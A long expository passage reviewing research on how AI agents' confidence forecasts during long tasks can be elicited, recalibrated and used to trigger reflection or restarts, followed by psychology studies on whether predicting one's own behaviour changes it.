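The working agent has the whole run in its context, but it is judging its own work. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured how much authorship alone affects confidence. They gave six open models multiple-choice questions, placed an answer either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message, and asked how confident the model was that the answer was correct. They did this for all four options, so most of the answers attributed to the model were ones it would not have chosen.

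On a percentage scale, the models were on average 18 points more confident in an answer that appeared as their own. On a scale of words from "very low" to "very high", the difference was 27 points. The effect varied widely between models. On the percentage scale, it was 35 points for one Qwen model, 11 for GPT-5.2 and less than two for Llama 3.1 70B. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose presenting the answer as user input, which improves calibration without retraining. Some overconfidence remains even then, because the models' confidence in the four competing options still added up to well over 100 percent.

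*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) extends the finding to agents' actions. Models rated an action as safer and more correct when they believed it was their own than when the same action was attributed neutrally. A designer can avoid this cue by pasting the log into a new conversation and calling it the work of "an agent".

Stated confidence may also reflect how willing a model is to commit to its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence, and only then told them to choose between giving the answer to a user and saying "I don't know". In four models that answered without extended reasoning, confidence generally predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness. When the models rated their confidence in words, the AUROC was 0.05 to 0.26 higher for the choice than for correctness,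 depending on the model and question set. The models' internal probabilities for the answer options mostly showed no such gap.

A simple alternative explanation is that a model answers whenever its confidence is above some threshold. Confidence would then predict very well whether the model answers, even if it were just a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the internal probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model would answer, but barely predicted whether the answer was correct. The same gap appeared in four reasoning models.

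An agent halfway through a long run has often settled on a plan, so a forecast score of 85 may partly reflect its intention to continue with that plan. This extrapolates from evidence from single questions, but it is a reason to get a second forecast from a model that has not been doing the work.

A separate forecaster can still be inaccurate. The fresh instances that read the SWE-bench Pro logs were still overconfident, and so were the outside models in King and colleagues' experiment. On a benchmark of office workflows, where the agents succeeded 39 percent of the time, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model had a calibration error of 0.49 and GPT-5.6 Sol had one of 0.58 when they simply gave a probability. Qwen's AUROC was 0.60, while GPT-5.6 Sol's was 0.50, no better than guessing. Asking Qwen for ten true-or-false verdicts and using the share of "true" answers as the forecast didn't reliably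 help. On software repairs, this method reduced AUROC from 0.66 to 0.54.

Where the working agent writes its forecast seems to matter less. Li and colleagues collected confidence alongside the tool call, in a tag just before it, and through a separate model call after each step. In the one model they tested this way, confidence was weakly predictive early in the run and strongly predictive at the end with all three methods.

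### Asking for bugs first

The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment normally read a finished code change and estimated the chance that it was correct. Under another version of the prompt, they had to look for problems and report them before giving an estimate. One change, which failed, added an identifier to the list of fields that a library search fetches. The standard reviewer gave it an 85 percent chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later step would still leave the identifier out of the results, and gave it 25 percent.

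Calibration improved for all three models, but most of the code changes they reviewed had failed, so any prompt that lowered their forecasts would have improved it. To see whether searching for bugs also added information, Kaddour and colleagues measured how far each forecast fell between the two prompts. If the models were finding real bugs, forecasts should have fallen further for code that failed than for code that passed.

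| Model | Calibration error | Average fall, code that passed | Average fall, code that failed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.42 to 0.30 | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 to 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 to 0.24 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 to 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.66 to 0.53 | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 to 0.57 |

The prompt lowered all of GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts by about the same amount and did not help identify failures. Simple recalibration of the standard reviews did better, with an error of 0.01, although Kaddour and colleagues don't report testing it on separate runs. Claude's and Gemini's forecasts fell further for failed code than for code that passed, which suggests that their reviewers found real faults. But neither difference is statistically significant. If the prompt had no such effect, chance would produce differences this large about 9 percent of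 the time for Claude and 18 percent for Gemini.

Each bug-finding review cost $0.52, compared with $0.23 for a standard review. A cheaper way to lower the estimates was to take the lower of the forecast made before the work and the standard review's estimate. This reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error to 0.32, almost as much as the search for bugs did. Taking the higher of the two left the error at 0.44 but gave the best AUROC of any method for that model, 0.68, so the most cautious estimate is not always the most useful for deciding which work to check.

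Kaddour and colleagues tried the bug-finding prompt only on finished code. Halfway through a run, many features are missing because the agent hasn't reached them yet, so the mid-task question should be what is likely to be wrong at the end.

### Tone and examples

Praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks can all change the confidence a model states. In the study that compared ways of weighting votes, Zhang and colleagues also put short remarks in front of questions to three small open models. Average confidence was 8.43 out of 10 without a remark. It rose to 8.81 after approval such as "Your last answer was perfect", to 8.61 after criticism and to 8.65 after nonsense about talking to a toaster. The increases were small, but the correlation between stated confidence and the models' internal probabilities fell from 0.27 to between 0.13 and 0.18.

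An instruction to make the stated confidence reflect the model's internal probabilities had no significant effect, but example scores in the prompt did. High examples pushed answers towards the top of the scale, and using the same score in every example made answers cluster. A template that shows the required format as "Forecast: 90" could have the same effect, so a blank or placeholder is safer. The wording should also stay the same between runs, because changing it could change the forecasts.

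### Supplying a record of past results

A model has no basis for estimating how often it succeeds at a kind of task unless its training or context contains that information. In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to predict, before answering a question, whether a judge model would grade their answer "great", "ok" or "bad". The questions covered medicine, factual knowledge, competition mathematics, scientific programming and general university subjects. Smaller models typically did no better than guessing. The researchers then gave each model a report card that described each set of questions and listed the model's most common grade on it.

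The card raised prediction accuracy by an average of 55 percentage points for Llama 3.2 1B and 37 points for Llama 3.3 70B, but accuracy hardly changed for three other models and fell by 10 points for the smallest one. A shorter card that left out the descriptions of the question sets worked notably worse. Ashley and colleagues used different questions to measure accuracy with the card and without it, so the gains are less precise than they look.

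Much of the improvement could come from copying the card. Llama 3.2 1B gained 91 points on competition mathematics, so it must have predicted at least 91 percent of its grades correctly. It could have done that by always predicting its usual grade, if nearly all its answers received the same one. The improvement is still useful, because many agents forecast less accurately than they would by always predicting their usual grade. But it doesn't show that the model could tell which of its answers would be unusually good or bad.

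For the agent rebuilding programs, a report card might show that the agent's last 20 programs of similar size passed 62 percent of the hidden tests on average, and that its midpoint forecasts averaged 81 percent. The report card should contain only results, because details of how the grader works may turn the agent's attention from the task to the grader.

### Recalibrating on past runs

The easiest fix is to keep the question the same and correct the answer. Suppose an agent rebuilds ten programs and forecasts its score halfway through each one. The designer works out a correction from the first six runs and checks it on the last four.

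| Run | Forecast | Actual score | Forecast minus 20 | Twice the forecast, minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 35 | | |
| 2 | 75 | 40 | | |
| 3 | 80 | 70 | | |
| 4 | 80 | 50 | | |
| 5 | 85 | 75 | | |
| 6 | 95 | 90 | | |
| 7 | 70 | 45 | 50 | 40 |
| 8 | 80 | 65 | 60 | 60 |
| 9 | 85 | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| 10 | 95 | 90 | 75 | 90 |
| Average error, runs 7 to 10 | 17.5 | | 7.5 | 5 |

In the first six runs, the forecasts averaged 80 and the scores averaged 60. The simplest correction is to subtract 20 from every forecast, which reduces the average error on the last four runs from 17.5 points to 7.5.

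The forecasts were also too close together. They ran from 65 to 95, while the scores ran from 35 to 90. The straight line that best fits the six runs, by the usual method of least squares, is

corrected forecast = 60 + 2 × (forecast − 80),

which is the same as doubling the forecast and subtracting 100. The average error falls to 5 points. Six runs are too few to trust the slope of such a line, however, and this one would turn a forecast of 45 into an impossible −10. Until there are a few dozen runs, subtracting the average error is safer.

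Neither correction changes the order of the forecasts, so run 9 still ranks above run 8, even though run 8 scored higher. When a model's forecasts before starting work are nearly all the same, as Gemini 3 Pro's were, recalibration can only replace them with a figure near the overall pass rate.

For pass probabilities, Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line to keep the results between 0 and 100 percent. With either method, forecasts made a quarter of the way through a run need a different correction from those made near the end, because average confidence changes during the run. Forecasts also need to be checked against actual scores again when the model, kind of task or wording changes.

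### Three sample questions

For a forecast that goes only into a log, a fresh instance could receive the task and the log so far, with this question:

> The final score is the percentage of hidden tests that the finished program passes. If this agent continues to its time limit without outside help, what score do you expect on average? Give a whole number from 0 to 100, then a range that you think has an 80 percent chance of containing the score.

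This wording defines the number and avoids presenting the work as the forecaster's own. It also produces figures that are easy to recalibrate.

If the forecast is meant to help the working agent, a question about the parts is more useful:

> List the main features that the hidden tests probably cover. For each one, estimate its share of the tests and the percentage you expect the finished program to pass. Say what you have checked by running the program and what you have not.

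A script can then calculate the weighted average. The agent may still overrate its own work, but its answer shows which features it hasn't checked, so it can test them.

For deciding whether a person should inspect a run that will end in a pass or a fail, the question could combine a search for problems with the past record:

> Of the last 40 runs on tasks like this, 14 passed. Look for reasons this run might fail, including work the agent may not finish in time. Then give the probability, from 0 to 100 percent, that the final result meets every requirement. Partial completion counts as failure.

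This approach uses the most compute of the three, and for some models, searching for problems may only lower the forecast. But it gives the person a list of specific faults to check, which recalibration can't.

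## Using a forecast to correct course

There is little evidence so far that merely asking an agent for a forecast improves its work. Acting on the forecast has raised success rates in several experiments, though some of the gain probably came from the extra computation.

### The effect of asking

In their comparison of stated and internal confidence, Zhang and colleagues tested whether asking a model for a confidence score changes how well it answers. They gave 30 open models eight sets of short multiple-choice questions, both with and without the request. Accuracy did not change. On a scale where random guessing scores 0, models trained to follow instructions averaged 0.367 with the request and 0.370 without it. In base models, which have only learned to continue text, the request slightly lowered the internal probabilities behind the answers but did not affect accuracy.

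These models wrote the answer before the confidence score, so the score couldn't influence the answer. The closest evidence from long tasks has the same limitation. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked web research agents to state their confidence alongside their final answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 30.5 percent of the BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with the 30.0 percent its developer had reported. That suggests the request didn't greatly reduce accuracy, though the two tests may have differed in other ways. An agent that makes a forecast mid-task still has much of the work to do, so the forecast has more opportunity to affect the result.

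Huang, Kwak and An (2026) studied conversations that continued after the model stated its confidence, in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*. They asked six models 1,236 yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, medicine and hate speech, then sent up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. In one version, the models also rated their confidence from 0 to 5. The researchers counted a model as resisting persuasion if it hadn't switched from a right answer to a wrong one after four messages.

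Asking models for their confidence lowered their average resistance to persuasion in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. GPT-4o-mini's resistance fell by an average of 18.7 percentage points, and Qwen 2.5 72B became less resistant under every persuasion strategy on all three sets. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, mostly became more resistant, as did Mistral 7B on the general and medical questions. When models gave up a right answer, their confidence had usually been falling from one message to the next.

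Huang and colleagues counted only changes from right to wrong. A model that changes its answers more easily might also correct more of its mistakes, which would be useful halfway through a task. The experiment shows that asking can make some models more likely to change an answer, but not whether this would help an agent overall.

Written confidence can also affect a model's behavior when someone else supplies it. In *Nudgeability* (2026), researchers took a model's unfinished reasoning, added words expressing either confidence or doubt, and let the model continue. It could then answer alone or delegate to a tool. Adding doubt instead of confidence raised the delegation rate in all 18 combinations of open model and task, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. But whether a model changed its behavior on a problem was only weakly related to whether it could solve that problem unaided. By the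 researchers' measure, the median share of changes that were well targeted was 42 percent.

A forecast left in an agent's context might have a similar effect, whether or not it is accurate. An agent that sees a forecast of 90 could skip a test it needs, and one that sees a forecast of 40 could redo sound work.

### Keeping doubts in memory

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, by a different group also led by a Zhang, offers a more direct test on tasks with many steps. It separates the effect of keeping an agent's doubts in its context from the effect of making the agent reconsider.

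In the memory part, the agent's history keeps its confidence in each action, from 0 to 1, and its explanation, which covers its concerns, information that might be missing and the alternatives it considered.

The reflection part begins when confidence falls below a threshold, normally 0.85:

1. The agent receives a new prompt containing its proposed action and its stated concerns, with an instruction to address them.
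2. It generates three alternative responses, each with an action and a new confidence figure. If a response is still below the threshold, the agent can revise it, for up to three rounds.
3. The system adds up the confidence figures for each distinct action, divides by three and chooses the action with the highest total.
4. If that total is still below the threshold and the agent has been working from only its last few steps, the system loads the full history and repeats the process once.

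Suppose two of three responses propose going to the shelf, with confidence of 0.85 and 0.80, and the third proposes examining the desk, with confidence of 0.90. The shelf scores (0.85 + 0.80)/3 = 0.55 and the desk scores 0.90/3 = 0.30. The agent goes to the shelf because the score depends on agreement between responses as well as confidence.

One test task was to examine a bowl under a desk lamp in a simulated home. The ordinary agent found the bowl on a desk with no lamp, then spent the rest of its 50 steps picking the bowl up, putting it down and looking at the desk again. The reflecting agent began the same way. At its fourth step it proposed looking around once more, with a confidence of 0.80, and noted that it hadn't seen the lamp. This triggered a reflection, and the agent searched elsewhere, found the lamp and finished in about ten steps.

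The explanation was useful here because it identified what was missing, as it did when an agent planned a market report on Japan's elderly population. The agent gave its first plan a confidence of 0.88, below the 0.95 threshold for research tasks, and noted that the plan might need official population projections and more detail on each type of spending. The revised plan included both and covered nine topics instead of four. Across 100 research tasks, however, the overall improvement was small. Reports from the full system scored 51.97 out of 100, compared with 50.62 for an existing research system using the same model.

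Zhang and colleagues measured success rates on 140 household tasks from ALFWorld and 140 online shopping tasks from WebShop:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Confidence and reasons kept in memory | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Review of every step, without confidence | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Majority vote among six samples at every step | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Reflection on low-confidence steps only | 72.9% | 38.6% |
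| Memory and reflection together | 74.3% | 42.9% |

Keeping confidence and reasons in memory added only about three successes on each benchmark, too few to distinguish from chance. It is also unclear whether the ordinary agent stated its confidence, because its published prompt contains no request for it, yet the results include confidence figures for that agent. If it did, the small gain came from keeping the answers in memory; otherwise, the gain also includes any effect of asking for them.

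Reflection made a larger difference, but it also used more computation. The majority vote is the most useful comparison because it uses extra samples without asking for confidence. Voting alone gave more than half of the full system's gain over the ordinary agent on both benchmarks. The full system beat voting by about seven tasks on ALFWorld and eight on WebShop, which is encouraging but not conclusive with 140 tasks in each set. None of these methods triggered the same three-sample reflection at random steps, which would have shown more directly whether low confidence identified the right moments to reflect.

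The threshold determines how much extra computation the agent uses. In a separate set of ALFWorld runs with full history, a threshold of 0.85 triggered reflection at 36 percent of steps, and the agent completed 87.9 percent of the tasks. Raising the threshold to 0.90 triggered reflection at 77 percent of steps, and the agent completed 92.1 percent. At 0.95, the agent reflected even more often but completed slightly fewer tasks, 90.0 percent.

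Zhang and colleagues estimate that their system used about 1.4 times as many tokens per ALFWorld run as the ordinary agent. In the table, the success rate rises from 63.6 to 74.3 percent, which is 1.17 times as many successes, so each success would take about 20 percent more tokens. These figures don't support their argument that the higher success rate reduces the tokens used per success. The extra tokens may still be worthwhile if a success is valuable enough.

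### What reflection repairs and what it breaks

Zhang and colleagues write that the full system corrected 14.3 percent of the ordinary agent's failures and lost 3.6 percent of its successes. Taken literally, that would be about seven of 51 failures corrected and three of 89 successes lost, a net gain of four tasks. The success rates imply a net gain of 15. The percentages fit only as shares of all 140 tasks:

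| | Full system succeeded | Full system failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent succeeded | 84 | 5 |
| Ordinary agent failed | 20 | 31 |

The full system therefore succeeded on 20 of the 51 tasks that the ordinary agent failed, or 39 percent, and failed on five of the 89 that the ordinary agent completed, or 6 percent. If the two systems were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 only about four times in a thousand. But each system ran the tasks from the start instead of continuing from a copy of the same half-finished run, so something other than reflection may have caused some of the 25 differences.

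In one of the losses, the agent correctly identified a pen on a desk, but its confidence was low enough to trigger a reflection. It then reconsidered whether the pen was a pencil, searched a drawer and ran out of steps. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models sometimes treat a request to reconsider as a sign that they were wrong.

Reflection can also make an agent more confident without improving its plan. Zhang and colleagues compared confidence before and after reflection and found that it often rose most in runs that failed. This was partly because successful runs tended to start with confidence above 0.9, which left little room for an increase. But some failed runs showed what the researchers call "delusional confirmation", in which the agent started out unsure, came up with a plausible but wrong explanation, and then committed to it with high confidence.

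A rise in confidence after reflection is poor evidence that the agent has fixed the problem. In the tests of different thresholds, confidence rose after more than 91 percent of reflections in every setting, even though 8 to 27 percent of runs failed. The procedure encourages this by prompting the agent to revise its response until its confidence is high enough or it runs out of attempts. Running the program again, or checking that the lamp is there, would be a better test of the new plan.

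### Restarting after a low final forecast

An alternative is to let the agent finish, ask how confident it is in the result, and start again if its confidence is too low. Ou and colleagues tested this on the English and Chinese versions of BrowseComp. The agent made up to ten attempts, stopping once its confidence in an answer reached a threshold. If no answer reached it, the system submitted the one with the highest confidence.

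They tried three kinds of restart. The agent began from scratch, read a summary of its previous attempt, or received a list of its earlier low-confidence answers with an instruction to find a different answer.

The confidence figures didn't need to be calibrated. DeepSeek-V3.1's answers were right only 53 percent of the time when it stated a confidence of 90 to 94, but answers with a confidence below 70 were almost never right. Ou and colleagues used a separate set of questions to find the lowest confidence level above which answers were more accurate than average by a chosen margin.

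The table gives accuracy, with the average number of attempts in brackets.

| Method | gpt-oss-120b, English | gpt-oss-120b, Chinese | DeepSeek-V3.1, English | DeepSeek-V3.1, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 33.8% (1) | 38.0% (1) | 29.5% (1) | 51.1% (1) |
| Majority vote | 47.5% (10) | 50.5% (10) | 36.7% (10) | 59.9% (10) |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 52.2% (10) | 53.3% (10) | 38.7% (10) | 59.9% (10) |
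| Restart from scratch | 52.1% (3.8) | 51.6% (2.3) | 41.3% (5.7) | 59.2% (3.4) |
| Restart with a summary | 48.7% (3.3) | 49.2% (2.1) | 40.1% (5.6) | 53.4% (3.7) |
| Restart with earlier answers ruled out | 54.5% (3.9) | 54.0% (2.4) | 41.8% (5.7) | 54.3% (3.7) |

Restarting from scratch beat a simple majority vote in three of the four cases and came within a point of it in the fourth, using between a quarter and three-fifths as many attempts. Extra computation can't explain that result, because the vote used more. Whether a question got another attempt depended partly on the agent's confidence.

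Ruling out earlier answers gave the best accuracy in three cases, but for DeepSeek-V3.1 on the Chinese questions it scored about five points lower than starting fresh. That model answered half of those questions correctly on its first attempt, so the system may have ruled out correct answers more often.

A very strict threshold creates a similar problem. With gpt-oss-120b, the strictest of three settings made the agent retry more questions it had already answered correctly. The middle setting did better until the system reached the full ten attempts.

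Li and colleagues compared restarting with the mid-run reflection of *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, using two models and three sets of research questions. When using reflection, the agent reflected whenever its confidence in a step fell below 80 percent. When using restarts, it started over if its final confidence was below 90 percent, and it had to give a different answer each time. The researchers counted every step, including those spent on reflection and abandoned attempts. For a similar number of steps, restarting was more accurate with both models on all three sets, and its accuracy kept rising as they allowed more attempts.

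A likely reason is that confidence predicts the result much better at the end of a research task than in the middle. Research agents also often change direction without help, so a mid-run reflection may only prompt a correction they would have made anyway.

However, these tasks suit restarting because a web search leaves nothing to undo. In Zhang and colleagues' ALFWorld experiment, an agent that used memory and reflection mid-run succeeded on 74.3 percent of tasks in a single run. Reflexion, an earlier method in which an agent writes down lessons from failed attempts before retrying, succeeded on 67.9 percent at the third attempt. Restarting is also less attractive when one attempt takes weeks, as on the largest *MirrorCode* tasks. Midpoint confidence was more informative on command-line tasks too, so the comparison might differ there.

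### Counting the false alarms

The results from Li and colleagues can be used to calculate how many runs a confidence threshold would flag. On average, 62 percent of their research runs failed. A midpoint threshold of 80 percent caught 62 percent of the failures, and 68 percent of the runs it flagged went on to fail.

In 100 runs, that means catching 0.62 × 62 = 38.4 of the 62 failures. The threshold would flag 38.4/0.68 = 56.5 runs in total, including about 18 of the 38 that would have succeeded. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

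| When and how the rule flags a run | Failing runs flagged, out of 62 | Good runs flagged, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, confidence below 80% | 38 | 18 |
| Midpoint, confidence below 90% | 60 | 33 |
| End, confidence below 80% | 29 | 2 |
| End, confidence below 90% | 47 | 6 |

The threshold in the first row is hardly better than chance. Picking 56 or 57 runs at random would catch 35 failing runs and interrupt 21 or 22 good ones. The higher midpoint threshold flags nearly every run. At the end of the run, a 90 percent threshold catches about three-quarters of the failures and flags only one in six good runs.

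These counts are approximate because they combine averages from fifteen model-benchmark pairs. The agents rated their next action rather than predicting the final result, so a direct forecast might do better at the midpoint.

False alarms become more common if a rule checks every step. Suppose a good run has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each of 30 steps, and the steps are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 percent. The steps of a real run are related, so the figure would usually be lower. Even so, a rule that ends a run after one low forecast needs a much lower threshold than a rule applied at a single checkpoint.

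### When intervening pays

Whether false alarms matter depends on what happens to a run after the rule flags it. Let *f* be the chance that the run would fail if left alone. Let *r* be the chance that the intervention would rescue a failing run, and *h* the chance that it would ruin a good one. The intervention changes the chance of success by

*fr* − (1 − *f*)*h*.

If the intervention costs *c*, as a fraction of the value of a success, it pays when this change is greater than *c*. Rearranging gives

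*f* > (*h* + *c*)/(*r* + *h*).

The ALFWorld results give a rough example, with *r* = 20/51 = 0.39 and *h* = 5/89 = 0.056. If computation were free, using the full system would be worthwhile whenever the chance of failure was above 0.056/0.448, or about 13 percent. Suppose instead that a success is worth five times the cost of an ordinary run. The full system adds 0.4 of a run's cost, so *c* is 0.4/5 = 0.08 and the threshold rises to about 30 percent. Both *r* and *h* are averages over all tasks, and the runs that the agent forecasts are most likely to fail may be harder to rescue.

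For a restart that throws away the old run, the rule is simpler. If a fresh attempt has a chance *s* of succeeding, then *r* = *s* and *h* = 1 − *s*, and the condition becomes

*f* > 1 − *s* + *c*.

Ignoring the resources used, a restart helps only if the current run is more likely to fail than a new one. The next table shows the change in successes per 100 runs, calculated from the false-alarm figures. It assumes that every flagged run is restarted once and that its old answer is lost.

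| When and how the rule flags a run | If 38% of fresh attempts succeed | If 20% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, confidence below 80% | +3.4 | −6.8 |
| End, confidence below 90% | +13.9 | +4.3 |

The first column assumes that flagged tasks are no harder than the rest. Restarting at the midpoint then gains a few successes and saves the computation needed to finish the flagged runs, but it still uses about eight extra runs' worth of computation per additional success, compared with about four for restarting at the end. In practice, agents are likely to be less confident on harder tasks, so fresh attempts at those tasks would succeed less often. If only 20 percent of them succeed, restarting at the midpoint loses more successes than it gains, while restarting at the end still helps.

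It therefore matters whether a low forecast reflects a hard task or a bad attempt. Hathidara found that an agent trained to forecast could recognize from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. If the task is beyond the agent, it is unlikely to succeed on another attempt, and handing the work to a person or a stronger model may give a much higher *r*.

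A designer can also reduce *h* by keeping the original work. When no attempt reaches the threshold, the restart system of Ou and colleagues chooses the answer with the highest confidence, even if it came from an earlier attempt. A coding agent could save a copy of its program before trying a new approach, then keep whichever version matches the original program on more test inputs.

For an intervention that does no harm, such as running extra tests on a copy of the program, *h* is zero and the rule becomes *f* > *c*/*r*. If the tests use resources worth 1 percent of a success and would save one failing run in ten, they are worth running whenever the chance of failure is above 10 percent. If nearly every run is above that level, the agent should run the tests every time without forecasting. A forecast helps only when it puts some runs above the threshold and others below it.

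When the final score is a percentage, the agent should compare the expected scores with and without the intervention. A forecast of 40 doesn't justify intervening if the program is so hard that no available change would raise the score. In the earlier example, the agent forecast 79 overall but expected to pass only 40 percent of the date-handling tests, which made up a fifth of the total. If extra work would raise that pass rate to 85 percent, the overall score would rise by 0.2 × 45 = 9 points. If taking time from other features would lower the score by 3 points, the agent should still make the change, for a net gain of 6. Perfecting the parser, which already passes 95 percent of its tests and accounts for 30 percent of the total, could add at most 1.5 points.

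## What happens when people predict their own results

Psychologists have often asked a randomly chosen group of people to predict their own behavior or results, then compared them with people who made no prediction. Few such experiments have been done with agents on long tasks. In people, making a prediction can somewhat increase the chance of doing simple things they already approve of, such as getting a vaccination, though the effect is smaller in the more careful studies. There is little evidence that predicting a result on a demanding task improves the result.

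Most of these studies report a standardized effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ. An effect of 0.2, which researchers usually call small, means that the average person who made a prediction did better than about 58 percent of those who didn't.

### Predicting one's own actions

Sherman (1980), in *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction*, asked some people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 49 percent said they would. When the request came later, 31 percent of this group agreed, compared with 4 percent of people who had made no prediction.

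The predictions were 18 points higher than what the same people went on to do, but 45 points higher than what people did when they had made no prediction. Predicting therefore moved people's behavior toward the forecast, closing more than half of the 45-point gap. Comparing the forecasts only with the forecasters' own behavior would not have revealed this effect.

*Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues, 1987) reports a test of the same approach with students at Ohio State University. On the evening before the 1984 presidential election, the researchers telephoned 60 registered students and asked 32 of them, chosen at random, whether they expected to vote. All 32 said yes and gave their main reason. Between 81 and 88 percent of them voted, compared with 57 to 64 percent of the other 28. The ranges depend on how the researchers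 counted students who said they had voted elsewhere.

That is a large difference, but the sample was small. On the lower count, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 47 points. A similar experiment with 62 unregistered students had raised registration by about 10 points, which was not statistically significant.

*Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout* (Smith, Gerber and Orlich, 2003) repeated the voting experiment with a larger group that was more representative of American voters. It found no evidence that making a prediction increased turnout. The study took place in a New England town of about 50,000 people, according to J-PAL, a research center for randomized trials.

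Asking people to plan an action may make them more likely to do it than asking them to predict whether they will. Nickerson and Rogers (2010) tested both in phone calls to voters during the 2008 presidential election. *How to increase voter turnout* (Jarrett, 2010) reports that the experiment covered 155,669 people on Pennsylvania's electoral roll. To prompt a plan, callers asked people what time they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Making a plan increased turnout, while making a prediction increased it only marginally.

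Researchers now call this influence of questions on later behavior the question-behavior effect. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour*, combined 116 published tests with about 55,000 participants and found an average effect size of 0.24. However, small studies with large positive effects were more common than those with weak or negative effects, which suggests that some unfavorable results were never published. When the researchers added estimates for 18 missing results, the average fell to 0.15.

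*Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomized trials with more than 100,000 participants. The questions covered attitudes and past behavior as well as predictions, and the average effect on behavior was only 0.06. The six trials with preregistered protocols showed no effect on average. Preregistration means that researchers record their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose the most favorable outcome afterwards.

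The last column of the table approximately converts each effect into a percentage, for a behavior that half of people would perform without being asked a question.

| Studies | Effect size | Share who act, instead of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues, laboratory studies | 0.38 | 67% |
| Wood and colleagues, field studies | 0.17 | 58% |
| Wood and colleagues, all studies | 0.24 | 61% |
| Wood and colleagues, corrected for missing results | 0.15 | 57% |
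| Miles and colleagues, not preregistered | 0.09 | 54% |
| Miles and colleagues, preregistered | −0.02 | 49% |
| Miles and colleagues, all trials | 0.06 | 53% |

The preregistered trials don't settle the question, because their results varied a good deal and Miles and colleagues still found an effect of 0.07 in the 22 trials with the lowest risk of bias. Long, Huberts and colleagues (2025) found in *The mere-measurement effect of patient-reported outcomes* that patients who had answered health questionnaires were 17 percent more likely to show the desired result, often attendance at a vaccination or checkup. That estimate comes from seven articles with quite different results. An effect of more than 20 points, like the one in Greenwald and colleagues' voting experiment, now looks unlikely in most settings.

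Wood and colleagues found that the effect was larger for easy and socially desirable actions, and smaller when more time passed between the question and the action. Questions about risky or undesirable behavior had no significant effect. The research is therefore a weak guide to long, difficult tasks, where the result depends on skill as well as on whether someone acts.

### More effort without higher scores

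Finney, Miller and McGoey (2025), in *Increasing Expended Effort on Low-Stakes Accountability Tests via Priming*, looked at whether such questions raise test scores. They studied 2,204 graduating university students who had to take a test of intercultural competence. The score had no consequences for the students, so they had little reason to try hard.

Before the test, two of three randomly assigned groups answered three questions about how much effort they intended to make. One group's questions appealed to a positive self-image, such as being a conscientious test-taker, and the other group's appealed to the university's creed. The third group took the test without answering these questions.

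| Questions before the test | Reported effort (1 to 5) | Time on the test | Score (150 to 180) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 38.4 minutes | 172.2 |
| Self-image | 4.40 | 38.7 minutes | 172.0 |
| University creed | 4.35 | 39.5 minutes | 171.5 |

The self-image questions significantly raised only reported effort (effect size 0.16), and the creed questions significantly raised only time on the test (effect size 0.14). Students who had just promised to try hard may have been more inclined to say afterwards that they had. Both groups that answered questions scored slightly lower, but the differences were not significant.

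Finney and colleagues found one possible benefit. Without the questions, students from underrepresented ethnic groups scored about 2.4 points lower than white students, and with either version of the questions there was no significant gap. But the researchers tested five student characteristics against three outcomes, and in fifteen tests, one result with *p* = 0.04 could easily be chance.

They also describe an earlier experiment by McFadden and Finney (2025) in which new students took two tests in one session. Asking the students about effort again before the second test increased their effort on the more difficult test. Repeating a question partway through can therefore itself affect effort, at least in people whose interest is fading. The students had not yet been taught the subject, so nobody expected the extra effort to improve their scores.

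### Judging one's own learning

Judgments of learning are a more direct parallel to mid-task forecasts. In these judgments, people who are still studying predict whether they will remember something on a later test. Ingendahl (2025), in *On Reactivity to Immediate Judgments of Learning*, traces the current research to two studies with different results.

In experiments by Soderstrom and colleagues (2015), two groups studied related word pairs, such as "eye – color", and unrelated pairs, such as "penguin – coffee". Both groups had the same amount of time for each pair, but halfway through it, people in one group also predicted how likely they were to remember the pair. In a later test, everyone saw the first word of each pair and tried to recall the second. The group that made predictions remembered more of the related pairs than the other group did, and about as many of the unrelated ones.

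Mitchum and colleagues (2016) let people study each pair for as long as they liked, then asked for a prediction. This time, making predictions didn't improve memory for related pairs, and it reduced memory for unrelated ones. People who made predictions studied the unrelated pairs for about as long as people who didn't, so they learned less in that time.

*Do Immediate Judgments of Learning Alter Memory Performance?* (Ingendahl, Halamish and Undorf, 2025) combined the results of 175 experiments on 15,079 adults. On average, people remembered material better when they predicted how likely they were to remember it, with an effect size of 0.22. The effect was 0.44 for related word pairs and −0.09 for unrelated ones. Studies showing a benefit seem to have been more likely to be published, so the true benefit may be smaller and the true harm larger.

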